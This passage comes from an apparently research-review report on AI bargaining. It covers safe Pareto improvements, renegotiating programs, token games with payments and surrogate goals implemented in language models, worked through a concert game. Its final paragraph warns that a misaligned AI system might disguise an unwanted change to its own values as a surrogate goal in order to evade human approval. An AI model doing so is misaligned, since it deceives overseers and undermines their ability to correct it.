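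1. Everything player 1 adds is at least as good for both players as a. If player 2's program accepts none of it, the outcome is still a.
2. If player 2's program does accept some of it, the agreement set grows only by outcomes at least as good for both as a. The selection rule must be transitive, which means that adding such outcomes can't lead it to choose something worse for either player. Player 1 is therefore no worse off.
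3. Player 2 can reason in the same way about its own extension.
4. If both extend their offers, both sets contain the outcome that gives each player the larger of its payoff at a and its payoff at the Pareto meet minimum. The agreement set is therefore not empty, and neither player gets less than the minimum.

Earlier results by Matthew Rabin guaranteed the same payoffs as Theorem 3 to players who talk before a game and know each other's strategies. The theorem also allows players to be wrong about each other's programs. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2024), which summarizes the theorem, notes that Yudkowsky's proposal can also secure the Pareto meet minimum if everyone follows it, but that he didn't prove that each player would individually choose to do so.

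### What the guarantee is worth in the concert game

In the concert game, the Pareto meet minimum is (2, 1), the same as Stastny and colleagues' upper bound for a Bach follower paired with a Stravinsky follower.

Suppose player 1's program accepts only Bach and player 2's accepts only Stravinsky, so they would get (0, 0). Player 1's extension adds every outcome from (2, 1) to (4, 1), and player 2's adds every outcome from (2, 1) to (2, 2). The only outcome in both sets is (2, 1). The players can reach it with a shared random draw that picks Bach, Stravinsky or no deal, each with probability one third. The table compares the results, which were calculated for this report.

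| | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both insist and cannot renegotiate | 0 | 0 |
| Both insist but have extended their programs | 2 | 1 |
| Shared fair coin | 3 | 1.5 |

The extended programs give each player two thirds of what it would get from the coin.

If player 1 extended the offer to the coin, a player 2 that would otherwise have accepted Bach, worth 1 to it, could get 1.5 by refusing. An offer of (2, 1) doesn't reward refusal in this way. Any offer better for player 2 than the Pareto meet minimum gives it a reason to reject player 1's favourite outcome, which would make the theorem's assumptions about beliefs implausible.

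Further rounds of renegotiation may add almost nothing. DiGiovanni and colleagues consider programs that must find a strict improvement for both players in every round. Suppose player 1 believes that player 2 will probably have conceded nearly everything by the last round, as long as player 1 makes some small concession each time. Player 1 will then concede as little as possible in each round. If player 2 has the same belief about player 1, both end up barely above the Pareto meet minimum. For any number of rounds and any margin, however small, the paper constructs beliefs that keep the players within that margin of the minimum.

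The minimum is only a floor, and not necessarily the usual outcome. If player 1's program accepts only Bach and player 2's accepts either concert, they hear Bach and get payoffs of (4, 1). If both programs accept the coin, the selection rule may choose it.

### What the programs have to know about each other

The theorem assumes that each program can read the other exactly and recognise its structure, which has been difficult even for simple programs. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 prisoner's dilemma tournament in which programs received each other's source code, but analysing the code was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored it. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) calls early designs for program equilibria brittle because they depend on exact matches between programs. Two programs that made the same commitment in different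 code would fail such a test. Current agents run on neural networks, whose code reveals much less about what they will do, and their owners may not want to share it.

Parties can also make conditional commitments without publishing an agent's whole policy. DiGiovanni and colleagues mention smart contracts (programs that carry out transactions on a blockchain) and climate laws that take effect only if other countries pass corresponding ones. A party might put part of its agent's policy into a smart contract and keep the rest private.

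Both programs also need accurate information about what each outcome is worth to both players. Suppose player 1's program offers a lottery with equal chances of Bach, Stravinsky and no deal, meant to leave player 2 indifferent between insisting and accepting Bach. If Stravinsky is actually worth 3 to player 2 instead of 2, the lottery gives player 2 about 1.33, more than the 1 it gets from Bach, so player 2 gains by insisting. DiGiovanni and colleagues think methods for revealing private information conditionally could help, but their theorem covers only games with known payoffs.

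The players also have to use the same selection rule. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that this doesn't give them anything new to bargain over. Whatever outcome two players would have reached under one rule, they can reach under another by each offering only that outcome, so neither has a reason to prefer a particular rule. That seems right, but the cooking-game experiments showed that agents from separate training runs can fail to coordinate even when they have no conflict of interest, so developers would probably need to publish a standard. It could be a simple transitive rule, such as choosing the outcome with the largest total payoff and breaking ties in a fixed way.

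### Agreements that do not require readable code

In *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025), Sauerberg and Oesterheld look for safe Pareto improvements that need less transparency. They study promises that other players can check afterwards by watching what happens in the game. For example, players could promise not to use certain actions. They could also promise to act in the real game according to the result of a token game, and then play the token game by announcing moves that have no effect in themselves.

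In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026), Sauerberg and Oesterheld add payments between the players. They design a token game with the same strategic structure as the original, so that the players should play it in the same way, but with better payoffs. Here is how this could work in the concert game, if payoffs were amounts of money (an original calculation):

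| What the players announce | What they have promised to do | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both announce Bach | hear Bach | 4, 1 |
| Both announce Stravinsky | hear Bach, and player 1 pays player 2 1 | 3, 2 |
| Different concerts | hear Bach 40% of the time, and player 2 pays player 1 0.4 | 2, 0 |

Player 2's payoffs are the same as in the original game. Player 1's payoffs are halved and then increased by 2, which doesn't change how it ranks the outcomes or how it should weigh risks. If the players would have clashed in the original game, they should clash in this game too, but player 1 gets 2 instead of 0.

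All the gains go to player 1. This is unavoidable with payments alone, because hearing Bach already gives the largest total and no promise can improve on it for one player without hurting the other. If the game is to keep its structure, the other payoffs can improve only for player 1. Player 2 therefore loses nothing by signing but has no reason to sign.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also let the players sell an outside party a financial security whose value depends on the result of the token game. With these securities, safe improvements exist in almost every game that isn't purely competitive. Under stronger assumptions, the players can get the largest possible total payoff while keeping the original strategic structure and distribution of payoffs.

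This goes beyond the Pareto meet minimum, but the players have to agree on a binding scheme before they play, whereas Theorem 3 is about programs that each player would choose separately. Token games also rely on the players treating the new game exactly like the old one, which people and language models may not do.

### How a safety net can raise demands

A safe Pareto improvement helps players regardless of their original strategies, but they may choose different original strategies if they know that it is available. Similarly, people with good insurance may take more risks. In the concert game, the extended programs make a clash less harmful, which gives both players more reason to insist.

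The size of this effect is easy to see in the earlier game of Chicken, where each principal chooses an insisting or an adaptive agent. The table replaces the (0, 0) payoffs from a clash with the Pareto meet minimum.

| | Player 2 insists on Stravinsky | Player 2 adapts |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 insists on Bach** | 2, 1 | 4, 1 |
| **Player 1 adapts** | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

With the safety net, insisting never gives either principal less than adapting, and it gives more if the other side adapts. If both therefore insist, they avoid total breakdown but get only (2, 1), compared with about (2.67, 1.33) in the equilibrium without the safety net, where each insisted a third of the time.

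Whether they gain overall depends on how often they would otherwise have clashed. If each side would have insisted with probability s, independently of the other, the average payoffs without the safety net are 3(1 − s²) and 1.5(1 − s²). These fall below 2 and 1 when s² is above one third. So if the safety net leads everyone to insist, it pays only if more than a third of negotiations would have broken down without it. (These figures are an original calculation from the payoffs in the two tables.)

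DiGiovanni's agenda acknowledges this problem and warns that counterparts will take part in a safe Pareto improvement only if doing so doesn't encourage higher demands. It sets out two possible conditions on the agent that offers one:

- **Participation independence:** the agent demands the same as it would have if its counterpart had not taken part.
- **Foreknowledge independence:** the agent demands the same as it would have if it had known, before choosing its demand, that its counterpart would not take part.

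An agent can meet the first condition without meeting the second. In DiGiovanni's example, an agent demands 60% of a pie whether or not its counterpart takes part, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known in advance that the counterpart would not. It chose the higher demand because it expected the counterpart's participation to limit the damage if bargaining failed.

The principals in the Chicken example do the same. Each submits a program that insists against everyone, so they satisfy participation independence, and a counterpart can't provoke a higher demand by joining the scheme than by staying out. But both sides can still raise their demands beforehand. If a principal that expects a safety net then meets an insisting agent without one, both get nothing, so the scheme has made things worse with outsiders too.

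Foreknowledge independence would prevent both problems. If each principal still insisted only a third of the time, the one negotiation in nine that used to break down would end in the safety net instead, and the average payoffs would rise to about (2.89, 1.44). But a counterpart would have to verify what an agent would have demanded if it had known something different, which is the difficulty Friendly faced in reassuring Clippy. DiGiovanni says the exact argument for requiring foreknowledge independence is still unclear, though some researchers consider it important. Participation independence and the theorem's assumptions about beliefs are enough for the 2024 result.

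### Whether counterparts would punish an offer to renegotiate

Theorem 3 also assumes that a player who extends its offer doesn't expect others to bargain harder in response. In 2024, Macé and colleagues called the assumptions about beliefs mild, since a counterpart that bargained harder would seem to gain nothing. DiGiovanni is less confident and lists two objections in the agenda.

One problem is that the program in the paper makes its fallback offer too freely. Suppose player 1 insists on Bach and player 2 would normally accept either concert, so they get (4, 1). If player 2 learns that player 1's program has a fallback at (2, 1), it can stop accepting Bach. Player 1's payoff then falls from 4 to 2, while player 2 still gets 1. But against a more flexible counterpart, the same tougher program may get player 2 Stravinsky.

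DiGiovanni thinks the program should offer the fallback only to counterparts that don't bargain harder against players who offer one. Player 1's program would have to check what player 2's program does against a version of player 1 without the fallback. If that version would have got Bach, player 1 withholds the fallback, and player 2 gets 0 instead of 1 for refusing Bach. This would restore player 2's incentive to accept Bach, but DiGiovanni hasn't yet confirmed that a formal version works.

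The other objection is that agents may avoid reading each other's programs in detail, because knowing the details can make the reader easier to exploit. They might check only whether a counterpart uses safe Pareto improvements. An agent that never uses them could then treat every agent that does as easy to exploit, even one that demands at least as much as others do.

### Giving an agent something harmless to protect

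A surrogate goal may achieve a similar result without a program that inspects every counterpart. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless Bob leaves a market. Bob tells his AI agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success and at the same cost to herself. If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob's business is not harmed.

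According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016 and later developed the more general concept of safe Pareto improvements. Surrogate goals apply most directly to threats. They do not solve the concert game by themselves, because going to different concerts harms both players without either player choosing a separate punishment.

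Oesterheld and colleagues tested four ways to give language models a surrogate goal. Their 101 scenarios each paired an ordinary threat with an equally costly threat to burn money, and a successful method would make the model equally likely to give in to both. Explaining the goal in a prompt worked much worse than fine-tuning a model or using a three-step procedure. In the procedure, one call to the model detects a threat to the surrogate goal, another rewrites it as an ordinary threat, and a third responds to the rewritten version. The procedure also had the fewest side effects in other situations. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5, so the results are better evidence of how the methods compare than of what current models can do.

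The three-step procedure prevents the responding model from knowing that the threat is harmless. Oesterheld and colleagues worried that a model with this knowledge would be less inclined to give in, which would defeat the purpose. The procedure also comes close to foreknowledge independence, because the model responds as if nobody had made the threat harmless. Alice still needs evidence that Bob's agent works this way, but DiGiovanni suggests that verifying a change to an agent's goals may be easier than verifying all of its hypothetical demands.

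### Demands that are locked in too early

In a program game, both players commit to programs at the same time, and the programs then read each other. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* drops the assumption that the players commit simultaneously. It divides a negotiation at a time T, the first moment when both agents know which single program the other has committed to. Before T, each agent can commit to parts of its program, gather information or develop new ways to make commitments. A commitment may take time to reach the other agent and be verified.

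This delay can lead to clashing demands, as with the two AI systems whose successors must each demand 60%. It can also prevent renegotiation. If one agent has committed to "always Bach" and the other to "always Stravinsky" before either verifies the other's program, neither can add a renegotiation step. They get (0, 0), although both would have preferred (2, 1).

An agent could reduce this risk by committing to a renegotiation step before choosing its demand. In DiGiovanni's model, one capability that AI systems might develop is software that separates an agent's demands from its renegotiation procedure. The order may matter even more for surrogate goals. An agent that adopts the surrogate goal before choosing its demands has something at stake when it faces threats and a reason not to demand too much. If it chooses its demands first, it may set them higher because it knows the later surrogate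 goal will protect its principal.

Agents may still want to commit early, though the reasons are disputed. They may also refuse to look at each other's commitments. In DiGiovanni's model, player 1's agent might close its information channel while it prepares a more sophisticated program, to show player 2's agent that making an early demand can't influence player 1's agent. Player 2's agent might do the same, and both could then commit to incompatible demands without seeing each other's.

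DiGiovanni reports unpublished work suggesting that the main argument for renegotiation doesn't require simultaneous commitments, but says that this needs more careful checking. An agent that commits first could announce its program to influence the other's choice, and Theorem 3 doesn't account for this.

Developers could also rule out these methods by accident. For example, they might forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval, as a precaution against misalignment. If a conflict then left the system unable to ask for approval, it couldn't adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system can't consult humans. The exception would need careful limits, since a misaligned system might describe an unwanted change to its values as a surrogate goal.
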